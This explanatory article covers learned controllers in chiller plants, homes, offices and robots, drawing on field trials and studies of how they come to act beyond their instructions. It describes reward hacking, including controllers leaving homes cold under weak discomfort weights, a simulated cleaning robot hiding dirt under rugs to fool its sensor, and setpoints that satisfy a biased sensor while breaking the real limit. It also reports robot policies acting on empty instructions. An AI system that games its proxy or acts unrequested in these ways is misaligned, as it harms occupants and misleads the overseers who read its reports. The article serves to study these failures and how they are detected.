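# Learned controllers in buildings, plants and robots: how they come to act outside their instructions, and how they are watched and stopped

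## How a facility is controlled, and what counts as acting outside instructions

A learned controller is a control program that engineers train, on records of past operation or by trial and feedback, instead of specifying what it should do in each situation. Over the past decade, companies have put such controllers in charge of cooling in data centres and commercial buildings, and robotics laboratories train robot arms in a similar way. These machines can overheat a server hall or hit someone, so it matters whether they do only what the people responsible for them asked. Sometimes they do more, or something else. Defining this precisely requires knowing how a facility runs under ordinary control.

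A cooling plant and its computers together form a cyber-physical system. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, defines such a system as physical processes combined with computers that observe them through sensors and influence them through actuators, such as valves and motors.

### The layers of control in a chiller plant

A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. Pumps send the water through coils in the building's air handlers, where fans blow warm room air across the coils and the water heats up. The water then returns to the chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water, called condenser water. An outdoor cooling tower removes the heat from this second loop by evaporation. A large plant has several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that it can keep running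 if one fails.

The bottom layer of control consists of fast loops. A sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value, say 45°F), and an actuator changes how hard the compressor works until the two agree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the same arrangement across industry. Loops are often nested, with one supplying the setpoint for the next, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

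Supervisory control, the layer above the fast loop, chooses setpoints such as the 45°F target and decides which machines run. In most plants it follows hand-written rules called the sequence of operations. For example, the rules in *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021), from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, define a minimum chilled-water temperature for each chiller and a maximum for the plant, typically 60°F, and adjust the setpoint between them.

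Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that hand-written rules are hard to get right. For example, running the tower fans harder uses more fan power but makes the condenser water colder, which reduces the compressor's work. The best balance shifts with the weather, the cooling load and the number of machines running. In the operating data they plotted, the rule-based sequence held the condenser setpoint constant.

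All of this passes through the building management system (BMS), the computer system that reads the sensors and sends the commands. Besides heating and cooling, it may control fire systems, lighting, electrical supply and door access, according to NIST, which calls it a building automation system. Operators watch it on a screen and can change setpoints there.

Safety devices are separate from these layers. In refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants, a safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers often keep it independent so that a failure of ordinary control cannot disable it, although NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate. Buildings have simpler safety devices. In 4CD's *Building Automation Standard Specifications* (2022), written for a college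 district in California, the switches that detect water flow through a chiller are installed and wired at the factory, and the automation contractor does no work on them. Boilers usually arrive with flame-failure and high-temperature cutouts, according to ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls*. A bad setpoint from a higher control layer should therefore leave this protection in place. But a flow switch protects the chiller only against a loss of water flow, and would not respond if the top floor were getting warm.

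### Where the learned controller goes, and with how much authority

A learned controller usually sits in the supervisory layer, where it replaces the sequence of operations and leaves the fast loops alone. How much it may do there varies a good deal, and Google has used two arrangements in its data centres. From 2016, a learned system recommended settings, and operators vetted and applied them. The operators found this too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that by 2018 the system was sending its settings straight to the plant every five minutes. A local control system first checked each setting against its own limits, and Google had deliberately narrowed the learned system's operating range.

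Luo and colleagues, working at DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, used a similar controller at two commercial sites. At one of them it could set twelve quantities, including the water temperature of each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F), the flow of condenser water, the pressure that drives chilled water round the building, and the number of pumps and towers in use. A hand-written rule, rather than the learned model, picked the number of chillers to run. The BMS could alter any setting before passing it to the equipment, and the learned controller had no effect until an operator flipped a switch to enable it.

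A third kind of controller moves the equipment directly. Many learned robot policies work this way, turning camera images into motor commands with no human-chosen setpoint in between.

The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* with partners in December 2025. The guidance draws the line lower, between passive systems that recommend and active ones that influence control. It advises operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before anyone notices. By this definition, the 2018 Google system and the systems in the Trane trials were active. Operators supervised them and could take over at any moment, but nobody approved each setting.

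There is less public evidence of live use than the publicity suggests. Luo and colleagues ran their controller for three months at each of two sites, alternating days with the rule-based sequence, and measured energy savings of about 9% at a university and 13% at a mixed-use complex. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two field experiments, not a broad, durable rollout, and does not count Google's data centre system as reinforcement learning without a primary source showing that it is. In *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), Meta reports using reinforcement learning in its own data centres. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from the industry body Uptime Institute, finds that AI is increasingly used for data centre cooling and warns that the savings figures are not always comparable.

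### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs four ingredients. The *state* is what the controller observes; for Luo and colleagues, about 50 measurements of temperature, flow and equipment status, taken every five minutes. The *action* is what it sets, here the twelve quantities. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here the energy the plant used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward over time:

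$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step that counts, and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less.

Suppose that lowering the condenser-water setpoint by two degrees makes the tower fans use 3 kilowatt-hours more over five minutes and the chillers use 5 less. The reward goes up by 2, and training shifts the policy towards the lower setpoint in similar weather, even though no engineer has written a rule about condenser water.

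In the Trane trials, the policy was a search over combinations of settings. At each step the program generated up to 100,000 combinations, and ten neural networks, retrained daily, predicted how each would affect energy use and the measurements that had limits. The program discarded the combinations that looked likely to break a limit and usually chose the one with the best energy score from the rest. About one time in twenty, it tried a less certain option to gather data. The program could guarantee that its own settings stayed within their limits, but a limit on a resulting measurement, such as supply water no warmer than 45°F, held only if the prediction was right.

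Designers also choose how much future time the score covers. Luo and colleagues chose 15 minutes. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), the controller for four chillers at an Australian university plans with a 24-hour forecast, carries out only the first step, and then plans again.

Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations instead of a reward. People perform the task while a computer records the sensor readings and their actions at each moment, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded action from the recorded observation. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of robot policies that take instructions in words, mentions a low-cost two-armed robot that learned fine skills from 50 demonstrations, and a much larger model, π0, trained on about 10,000 hours of data from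 robots under remote human control. If the person giving the demonstrations always paused above a part before gripping it, out of habit, the policy would probably pause too, because nothing in the training separates the habit from the task. A reward for speed would tend to remove the pause. Some recent robot systems combine imitation learning with reward-based training.

### Uncommanded behaviour, and what resembles it

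Uncommanded behaviour is action that no instruction, setpoint or rule in force called for. It may be harmless, but it can also cause harm. For example, a learned controller told to cool a building using as little energy as possible might lower the pressure in the chilled-water pipes to save pump power, until the coils farthest from the pumps get too little water and one wing grows hot. If nobody had set a limit on that wing's temperature, the controller would have broken no limit, even though nobody asked for the wing to be hot.

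Four other things can look the same from the control room.

In a **component fault**, the command is right but a part fails to carry it out. *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) describes an example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve received the command to close but stayed open. The operators' display showed the command instead of the valve's position, so they acted on false information. Chiller plants have less obvious faults of this sort. Luo and colleagues found some sensors that had drifted and others that were stuck on one value.

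**An attack by an outsider.** An intruder who reaches the BMS through the office network could raise the chilled-water setpoint on a hot afternoon. The equipment would then follow an order from someone with no right to give it. Quality Digest, in an article on NIST's guidance, reports that the risk of such attacks grows significantly as owners connect building controls to corporate networks and the cloud. It can be difficult to tell an attack from a fault using the readings alone because, as Hugues and Cancila point out, a faulty sensor and a tampered one behave alike as far as the system can detect.

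**A controller can correctly follow a wrong instruction.** Kopetz and colleagues give the example of two systems that exchange temperatures, one using Fahrenheit and the other Celsius, so the same number means a different temperature in each. A setpoint of 45°F misread as 45°C becomes 113°F. The water is already far colder than that, so the chiller stops, as instructed. Luo and colleagues found a similar mismatch at their first site, where some sensors used different units from the written limits.

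One of Google's data centre operators was amazed to see the learned system use winter weather to make "colder than normal water", which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The operators had not expected this, but it was permitted, because they had let the system make that choice, within limits, to save energy.

This last case can be very hard to distinguish from uncommanded behaviour. In one of the Trane trials, the supply water had an upper limit of 45°F, measured by a master sensor in the common pipe. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master, so when the chiller was set to 45°F, the master measured its water at 43°F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to the 45°F limit. Luo and colleagues count this as a discovery, and they are right if the master sensor was accurate. If the master was the one that had drifted, the same setting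 would have sent out water warmer than the managers allowed, while every check showed compliance.

The reward and the limits are an attempt to write down the task, and they can miss part of it. Luo and colleagues found that a facility manager can easily tell whether a situation breaks a constraint, but can hardly list every constraint beforehand. So whether an action was uncommanded depends on the job that people actually handed over, and close cases take judgement. What the controller did in the hot-wing example can still count as uncommanded, even though it too did just what its reward favoured and the fault may well lie with whoever wrote the list of limits.

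Engineers often call such behaviour emergent, meaning that nobody designed it in and no single part shows it when inspected alone. The word does not imply that the machine intended anything. Formal accounts define emergence more carefully, in terms of wholes and parts. Emergent behaviour is not always uncommanded. The 47°F setting resulted from a reward, a limit and two mismatched sensors, none of which was remarkable alone.

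Uncommanded behaviour in learned controllers has four main causes. The written objective can leave something out, as it did for the hot wing. The controller can learn an unwanted habit from its training data, or the data can omit a condition. There is often no specification to check against in these cases because, as Hugues and Cancila note, data sets, rather than explicit requirements, define most learned functions. An instruction in ordinary language can leave a gap for the model to fill. For example, "clear the bench" does not specify which things on it are rubbish. Finally, several controllers, each within its own limits, can together push a shared water loop or a power grid into a state that none would have produced alone.

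## How a learned building controller arrives at behaviour nobody specified

Luo and colleagues published an unusually candid account of their chiller-plant trials, covering the savings as well as the failed models, conflicting limits and misleading sensor readings. The trials date from around 2021 and the learning method is no longer new, but they are still worth following closely because later trials in other buildings had much the same problems.

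### One decision, step by step

The controller's task was to save energy without breaking any limits. In symbols, Luo and colleagues write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\le a_t\le y,\qquad c_s(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c})\le u$$

The sum is the total reward, as before, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages it over everything that may happen while the policy $\pi$ is running. The settings $a_t$ must stay between a lower bound $x$ and an upper bound $y$. The function $c_s$ computes a quantity from the coming measurements, such as the highest supply-water temperature over the next 15 minutes, and $u$ is the limit on that quantity.

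Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements, which the engineers had picked from 176, and had about a minute to choose twelve settings. It generated variations on the current settings, most of them small and a few large. It dropped any variation that violated a limit on the settings and kept at most 100,000 of the rest.

Ten neural networks then judged each candidate. A network took in 62 numbers (the 50 measurements and the 12 proposed settings) and returned 25 predictions. One was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. The other 24 were the highest or lowest values that the measurements with limits would reach in that time. All ten networks had the same design, but each began from different random weights and saw the training data in a different order. They should therefore agree about situations that are common in the data and disagree about rare ones, so the spread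 of their answers served as a measure of doubt. A candidate survived only if, for every limit,

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $\alpha$ sets how much doubt counts (the engineers chose 1). Suppose the supply water has a limit of 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F. With a spread of 0.3 the sum is 44.9 and the candidate stays. With a spread of 0.6 the sum is 45.2 and it goes.

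The controller usually chose the surviving option with the lowest predicted power plus spread. In about 5% of decisions it explored, picking a surviving option at random with a bias towards low predicted power minus spread. Suppose the networks predict 500 kW for option A, with a spread of 10, and 510 kW for option B, with a spread of 40. The controller normally picks A, because 510 is lower than 550. When exploring, it is more likely to pick B, because 470 is lower than 490. B might turn out better than the model predicts, and trying it yields more information. At one decision every five minutes, the controller ran about 14 of these experiments a day. The engineers had designed it to explore, but nobody had asked for the particular settings it tried.

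The networks were retrained each day on the latest data, roughly 300 new examples, so the policy running on Wednesday differed slightly from the one an operator had watched on Monday. If no candidate passed the filter, the plant went back to its ordinary rules.

The savings of about 9% and 13% come from a fairly careful comparison. Luo and colleagues ran the learned controller and the ordinary rules on alternate days, threw out the first two hours after every changeover, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. Both controllers sometimes broke some of the limits, at comparable rates. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, when the machines have spare capacity, than on hot, busy days. The tests fell between the cool and warm seasons, so neither figure is an annual saving. The engineers had tuned the ordinary rules beforehand, so an untuned plant might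 have saved more.

### Learning from a wrong thermometer

The 47°F chiller setpoint, one of the controller's discoveries, shows that the same learning can do good or harm depending on a fact the controller cannot check.

The plant's limit of 45°F applied to the main sensor, but each chiller's fast loop held its setpoint using the chiller's own sensor. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one, so a setpoint of 45°F produced a reading of 43°F at the main sensor. The water was colder than the limit required, and colder water takes more energy to make.

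Nobody wrote a rule to correct for the mismatch. The networks took the chiller setpoint as an input and learned to predict the main sensor's reading, and in the data a setpoint of 45 went with a reading of 43. The same pattern implied that a setpoint of 47 would give a reading of 45, just inside the limit. The reward favoured the cheaper, warmer water, and the controller commanded 47. (The allowance for doubt would hold it very slightly lower, which the round numbers ignore.)

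The opposite error would occur if the chiller's sensor were accurate and the main sensor read 2°F low. This example is hypothetical, and Luo and colleagues reported no such event.

| | Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | Main sensor reads 2°F low (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Setpoint 45°F:** chiller sensor | 45°F | 45°F |
| main sensor | 43°F | 43°F |
| actual water | 43°F | 45°F |
| **Setpoint 47°F:** chiller sensor | 47°F | 47°F |
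| main sensor | 45°F | 45°F |
| actual water | 45°F | **47°F** |

Every reading is the same in both columns, so the networks would learn the same pattern and the controller would send the same command. The BMS would show full compliance throughout, even though in the second column the water leaves the plant 2°F warmer than the managers allow and the coils in the building remove less heat and moisture from the air.

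If the main sensor reads $b$ degrees above the true temperature (below it when $b$ is negative), a controller that pushes the reading up to 45°F delivers water at $45-b$. If the sensor reads 2 degrees low, for example, the water is at 47°F. The chiller sensor's error has no effect, because learning compensates for it. More data does not correct the main sensor's error, because all the data about the limit comes through that sensor. A technician could find the error in a minute with a third thermometer.

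### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

In the reversed case, the controller satisfied a reading that stood in for the water temperature. A reward is also a proxy, a number that stands in for the goal. *Reward hacking*, also known as specification gaming, occurs when the proxy reward rises while the goal suffers.

A controller needs no ingenuity to arrive at behaviour nobody specified. Suppose that heating an office before a winter morning uses 10 units of energy, and that the designer has set a discomfort penalty of 6 units for a cold room. Heating the room earns a reward of −10 and leaving it cold earns −6, so the optimal policy is to leave it cold. Longer training only makes the controller more reliable at finding that policy. If the penalty were 11, the same training would produce a warm office.

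Designers usually write the reward as $r=-E-wC$, where $E$ is energy, $C$ is discomfort and $w$ is the weight on discomfort. Suppose a cold morning without heating adds 6 degree-hours of discomfort (one degree too cold for one hour counts as one), and preventing it takes 10 units of energy. With a weight of 1, the discomfort penalty is only 6, so the controller gets a higher reward by leaving the heating off. Heating gives the higher reward only when $w$ exceeds 10/6, or about 1.67, so the controller leaves the building cold if the designer picks 1.5 and heats it if the designer picks 2.

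Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, found this threshold in a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with a heat pump. They trained two kinds of RL controller at each of twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. At the lowest weights the best policy was not to heat at all, and the house accumulated 2,390 degree-hours outside the comfort band over a two-week test, an average of about 7°C outside the band. They also tested model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with a physical model of the building instead of using a learned policy. MPC also began to heat only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, so the fault lay in the objective and a better learning algorithm would not have fixed it.

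*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a set of practice tasks on a simulated cooling plant. In the easiest task, which has no discomfort term and no limit on temperature, the optimal policy runs no chillers.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case from an occupied house in Indiana, where a learned controller adjusted the thermostat once an hour for a month in early 2025. The occupants had asked for 20°C, and 18°C between midnight and six. On one cold day the controller generally kept the house one to two degrees below those temperatures. It used 79.4 kWh that day, compared with 92.9 kWh under a constant setpoint on a day with similar weather. Mulayim and colleagues attribute the lower temperatures to the weight on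 discomfort in the controller's objective, which favoured saving energy in extreme cold.

Over the whole month, the controller used 20.9% less energy than constant-setpoint operation after correction for the weather, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 38.3%. When Mulayim and colleagues also corrected for the lower indoor temperature, the saving fell to 8.0%, so more than half of the original saving seems to have come from a colder house. The same correction reduced MPC's saving in that house less, from 18.1% to 11.3%.

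The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned controller. The first report came on the second day, when the house got quite cold. On the other two occasions, the room was at 18°C, the scheduled temperature for that hour. A tighter limit at the scheduled temperature would not have prevented those two complaints, because the schedule did not fully reflect what the occupants found comfortable.

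A controller may also be able to change what its sensor detects. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot in a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or throw a rug over it, and a sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. When trained only on the sensor's count, the robot reached 23 out of a possible 24 but delivered no dirt to the bin.

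Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt and for still holding undelivered dirt at the end. The new policy also scored 23 on the sensor, but it used no rugs. It removed dirt from three squares, delivered two of the four loads and was still carrying a third when time ran out. In this small world, each square that stops looking dirty is either a real delivery or one of the two penalised tricks, so the penalty exactly measures the gap between the sensor and the truth. This works because Osei knew every possible trick in advance, and nobody has such a list for a cooling plant.

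### Penalties and hard limits

Engineers can avoid the risk of a badly chosen weight by forbidding discomfort outright. They call this a hard constraint, and a weighted penalty a soft one. The way they choose weights in practice is not reassuring, since a review of 79 studies of RL for heating and cooling, cited by Liebeskind and colleagues, found 68 different reward structures, with weights chosen by trial.

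A hard constraint on a room's temperature turns out to be less hard than it sounds. Liebeskind and colleagues tested the usual way of imposing one in RL, which replaces the fixed weight $w$ with a multiplier $\lambda$ that adjusts itself during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d),\,0,\,\lambda_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the program's current estimate of discomfort, $d$ is the amount allowed (zero in this case), $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment, and the clip keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a ceiling. While discomfort exceeds the allowance, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises, which increases the controller's penalty for each degree.

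Zero discomfort was impossible in the simulated house, because a test could begin with the rooms outside the comfort band and the house had no cooling if it got too warm. The multiplier therefore rose in every run until it reached its ceiling of 100. Because the experimenters had picked that ceiling, they ended up choosing a weight, which they had set out to avoid.

All the controllers with hard constraints still let the temperature leave the comfort band, by 4 to 13 degree-hours over two weeks. The house's conventional controller did much worse, at 59, but it had no forecasts. Hard constraints also increased energy use compared with the largest ordinary penalty, by about 30% for the RL controllers and 7% for MPC.

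Luo and colleagues considered both approaches for the chiller plants. They found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings, since few facility managers could say how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to keep a clinic from being one degree outside its limits for an hour. They also found it impossible to guarantee a hard constraint on future measurements. Their filter is a compromise that needs no penalty values and keeps measurements within the limits as long as the predictions are right.

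The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so neither the score nor the filter accounted for anything that went wrong later. One of the plant's rules barred a chiller from switching on and off more than once in two hours, so the decision to shut one down depended on whether the others could carry the load for that long. The engineers knew the model could not predict that far ahead, so they left the number of chillers to a hand-written rule. The calculation would still have missed a slow effect that nobody had thought of, such as heat building up in a distant wing over an afternoon.

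### Limits that nobody could list in advance

A filter can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. The list for the chiller plants grew to 59 limits on settings and 24 on measurements after many discussions among the developers, Trane and the facility managers. The managers had never had to express their knowledge as explicit limits before.

Some of what they knew was hard to write down. One temperature limit that Luo and colleagues quote depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers, and some of these could change over time. In effect, the limit moved between two values as another measurement rose, with 3 degrees of leeway and an absolute cap. If that other measurement were the outdoor temperature, an experienced operator might remember the rule as "colder water on hot days". Writing it as an inequality requires the limit's two end values,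 the outdoor temperatures at which it starts and stops changing, the leeway and the cap, and any of these can be wrong.

The list of limits then caused problems that nobody had foreseen. Sometimes limits that were each reasonable together left no permissible setting, and the engineers had to trace which ones conflicted. At other times the ordinary rule-based controller took actions that the limits forbade the learned controller to take. Those actions were evidently acceptable, so Trane agreed to relax the limits. Some limits were so tight that both controllers kept breaking them.

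All these cases involve too many limits or limits that were too strict. Such cases dominate the record because an excessive limit is easy to notice when the controller stalls or misses savings that the old rules achieved. When a limit is missing, the controller keeps scoring well and the evidence appears elsewhere, perhaps as a complaint from a tenant on the top floor. Luo and colleagues describe no serious harm from a missing limit, which is encouraging, but such harm is also least likely in a three-month trial where engineers regularly compare decisions.

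### What the data leaves out

Even with a sound reward and a full set of limits, a learned controller depends on what its data contains. The chiller-plant developers began with less than a year of records of operation under the ordinary rules. These records seemed ideal for training because they showed competent operation, and the first models predicted energy use well.

The models predicted energy use well while ignoring the settings almost completely. The old rules were fixed, so many settings had hardly varied in the data, and the weather and the load were enough to predict energy use. This was fine for forecasting but useless for control, because the method consisted of using the model to predict the results of 100,000 different settings, and a model that ignores the settings predicts nearly the same result for all of them.

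The usual measure of error did not reveal the problem, so the engineers wrote new tests. They took conditions recorded at a real moment, changed one setting, and checked whether the model's prediction changed as an expert would expect. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. The engineers compiled a few dozen such relationships, and a new model's combined score on them became the main test of whether it could go into service.

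To get the model to pass the tests, the engineers cut its inputs to a handful of measurements and the settings that directly affected each prediction. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The model still missed some relationships, such as the effect of the number of condenser-water pumps, so they eventually discarded the data recorded under the old rules and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation. There was about a tenth as much of this data, but the settings in it varied. The controller's exploratory steps, which look like a nuisance to operators, helped make the model usable.

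Mulayim and colleagues had the same problem in the Indiana house. Their training data came from a month when the thermostat mostly stayed at one temperature. Some versions of their model predicted indoor temperature more accurately than the one they chose, but seemed to badly underestimate the heating's effect. During the trial, the chosen model's estimate of solar gain drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house, and the learned weight on the heat pump's energy fell to zero for reasons they could not explain. The controller still saved energy, so energy savings are weak evidence that a controller has learned how its building works.

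Buildings also change after the training data is collected, so the controller meets situations that no longer resemble those it learned from. This is called *distribution shift*. In a chiller plant, mineral scale and dirt build up on the heat exchangers and reduce performance over months or years, until someone cleans them and performance jumps back. Sensors slowly drift out of calibration, then return to it abruptly when a technician adjusts them. During the trials, the engineers also made several changes to the program that passed the controller's settings to the equipment.

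Good maintenance can cause this kind of problem. In the version of the 47°F example where the chiller's sensor was at fault, suppose a technician corrects the sensor one evening. The next morning, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit. The networks, trained on weeks of data from before the repair, would still predict 45°F. Daily retraining shortens the episode, but one day adds only 300 examples to the thousands that reflect the old calibration. This example is also an illustration; Luo and colleagues report only the sudden jump in readings after a recalibration.

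### From the simulator to the building

Training in a simulator avoids the shortage of varied data, because the designer can make a simulated building freeze as often as needed. However, the simulator's errors carry over into the policy.

A team from ETH Zurich, the Polytechnic University of Turin and Mitsubishi Electric measured this in a 23-square-metre office in Switzerland, cooled by water pipes in its ceiling. They trained a policy to adjust the valve on those pipes every five minutes and keep the room between 22 and 24°C in working hours (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024, *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*). The simulator was a simple thermal model, fitted to two weeks of data from the summer before. On a week of data it had not seen, the model's typical error was 0.59°C, which is a lot when the comfort band is two degrees wide. It missed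 sharp rises in temperature in the late afternoon, probably because the model left out the heat from lights and appliances.

In simulation, the learned policy used 15% less energy than the best set of hand-written rules and reduced temperature violations by 20 to 26% compared with the three sets of rules tested. In the real office, in the summer of 2023, it used about the same energy as the best rules and cut violations by about 68%. The simulator had overestimated the energy savings and underestimated the reduction in temperature violations.

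Partway through the experiment, the building's operators lowered the supply water temperature from 19 to 18°C for unrelated reasons. This raised the cooling power from about 600 to 750 watts, so every valve position now delivered more cooling. The team knew about the change, so they were able to train and install a new policy. On another day, the occupants opened a door to a cooler adjoining room and the temperature dropped sharply. The policy closed the valve, which was a sensible response even though its training had not included such an event.

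*Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test in the same office, this time without the simulator. A network first learned to copy 15 days of rule-based heating control, then kept learning by trial and feedback in the real room for about 14 days. Copying gives a safe start because the controller's first decisions resemble those of a system people already trust. However, it also passes on the gaps in the old system's data, and the controller learns to fill them while people are in the room.

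### What the later field trials found

Trials in real buildings are still few and mostly small. Before running their own month-long trial in Indiana, Mulayim and colleagues could find only 43 days of published RL trials in homes, spread over four studies. The trials with detailed results compare such different things that their percentages should not be ranked together.

| Trial | Scale | What the controller set | Compared with | Result |
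|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, around 2021 | Two chiller plants, three months each | Twelve plant settings | Ordinary rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Silvestri and colleagues, summer 2023 | One office, about seven weeks | One cooling valve | The best hand-written rules, run for six days in June | About 68% fewer temperature violations, similar energy |
| Silvestri and colleagues, a later heating season | The same office, about two weeks | One heating valve | Rules run in a simulated copy of the office | 40% less energy, 13% to 43% fewer violations |
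| Mulayim and colleagues, early 2025 | One house, one month | Thermostat setpoint | Constant setpoint, two winters earlier | 20.9% less energy, or 8.0% after correction for colder rooms |

The chiller-plant results are the oldest and nearly the smallest, but they are the most reliable because only those trials alternated the two controllers over the same weeks. The 68% figure for the Swiss office compares six days of rule-based control in late June with weeks of learned control in July and August, with a simple correction for temperature and sunshine. The 40% figure compares a real fortnight with simulated ones. The simulation's typical error was 0.53°C in temperature and 7.4% in energy, so a 40% difference probably reflects a real effect, but the smaller of the two comfort gains could easily be an artefact. The Indiana figures compare two heating seasons that were two years apart.

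The controllers also had different amounts of authority. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learned controllers that choose setpoints from those that take over the regulating loop underneath, and argues that each kind needs its own safeguards. The Swiss controllers moved a valve directly, while the one in Indiana could only send a suggested temperature to a thermostat. The thermostat had its own sensor in a different place and often switched the heating off earlier than the plan assumed, so the learning program received data in which the planned heating did not match the actual heating.

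No injuries or damaged equipment were reported in any of the trials, but problems with the connection between the learned controller and the building repeatedly interrupted them. In the Swiss office, the team discarded any day with at least 2.5 hours of lost connection. The Indiana controller stopped five times, for about seven days in total, because of failures in outside software or the measuring system. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, where failures frequently came from communication errors rather than the control algorithms.

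A lost command causes an hour or so of poor control when the controller's model is fixed, but a controller that learns as it runs can also learn something false from it. Suppose it sends the thermostat a command to heat, the message never arrives, and the house cools by a degree. If the log records the command as carried out, the next update uses the episode as evidence that heating makes the house colder. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat and training the controller on an hour's data only when the setpoint matches the command.

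## Robots and building agents that take instructions in ordinary language

Engineers gave each of the controllers described so far a single task, fixed before training began. Newer systems take their tasks from instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into movements of a robot arm. A language-model agent takes a request such as "the third-floor meeting room is stuffy" and changes settings in a building. Both can misinterpret an instruction, and the robot policies also tend to move when nobody has asked for anything.

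### Why a robot policy moves whatever the input

Engineers train VLA policies mainly by imitation learning. Each training sample pairs a camera image and an instruction with the movement that the demonstrator made next. In its simplest form, training searches for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i,\ell_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

where $o_i$ is the image and arm position in sample $i$, $\ell_i$ is the instruction and $a_i$ is the recorded movement. Many current policies use a more elaborate formula, but they learn from the same kind of pairs. The output is usually an action chunk, a short run of future movements that the robot begins to carry out before it calls the policy again.

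This training does not teach the robot to wait, because the data contain no examples of a robot with nothing to do. As Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete. Some teams also delete the steps in which the robot stands still, presumably because a policy that copies pauses can get stuck in them.

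The trained policy still returns a chunk of actions for every input. That chunk could keep the arm still, but training has never favoured this. If the instruction is blank and the picture shows a kitchen table, the nearest samples in the data all show an arm starting to move towards something, so the policy will probably output a similar movement. Robots in use will receive inputs like this because speech recognition can drop a sentence or pick one up from a nearby conversation, and because people ask for things that are not in the room.

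With some training sets, a robot hardly needs the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a vision-language-action (VLA) policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, against 47.8% for one trained with them. The training and test scenes were so alike that the policy could infer the task from the image. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a string of random letters, and the arm followed nearly the same path. When they removed the target object from the scene, the arm still went through the motion of grasping it, closing the gripper on empty space.

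One could conclude that these policies ignore language. Jang and colleagues found something more awkward.

### What six policies did without a task

Jang and colleagues ran six checkpoints (saved versions of trained networks) in LIBERO-Goal, a simulated kitchen with ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, turning on the stove and putting a wine bottle on a rack. All ten tasks use the same objects and layout, so the image alone doesn't show which task is wanted. The team took 200 starting states, 20 from each task, and ran each one several times with the same object positions and random seeds. They changed only the instruction, so any difference between two runs from the same state comes from the instruction.

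The usual score is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the instructed task. Jang and colleagues instead checked the goals of all ten tasks after every step, for up to 300 steps. They counted an episode as a *non-start* only if the robot completed none of the tasks, touched nothing and kept its hand within 5 cm of its starting position.

When given an empty instruction, the controllers started acting in all 1,200 episodes. Five of the six checkpoints completed a task nobody had requested in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, depending on the checkpoint. The instructions "do something" and "xxx" had much the same effect.

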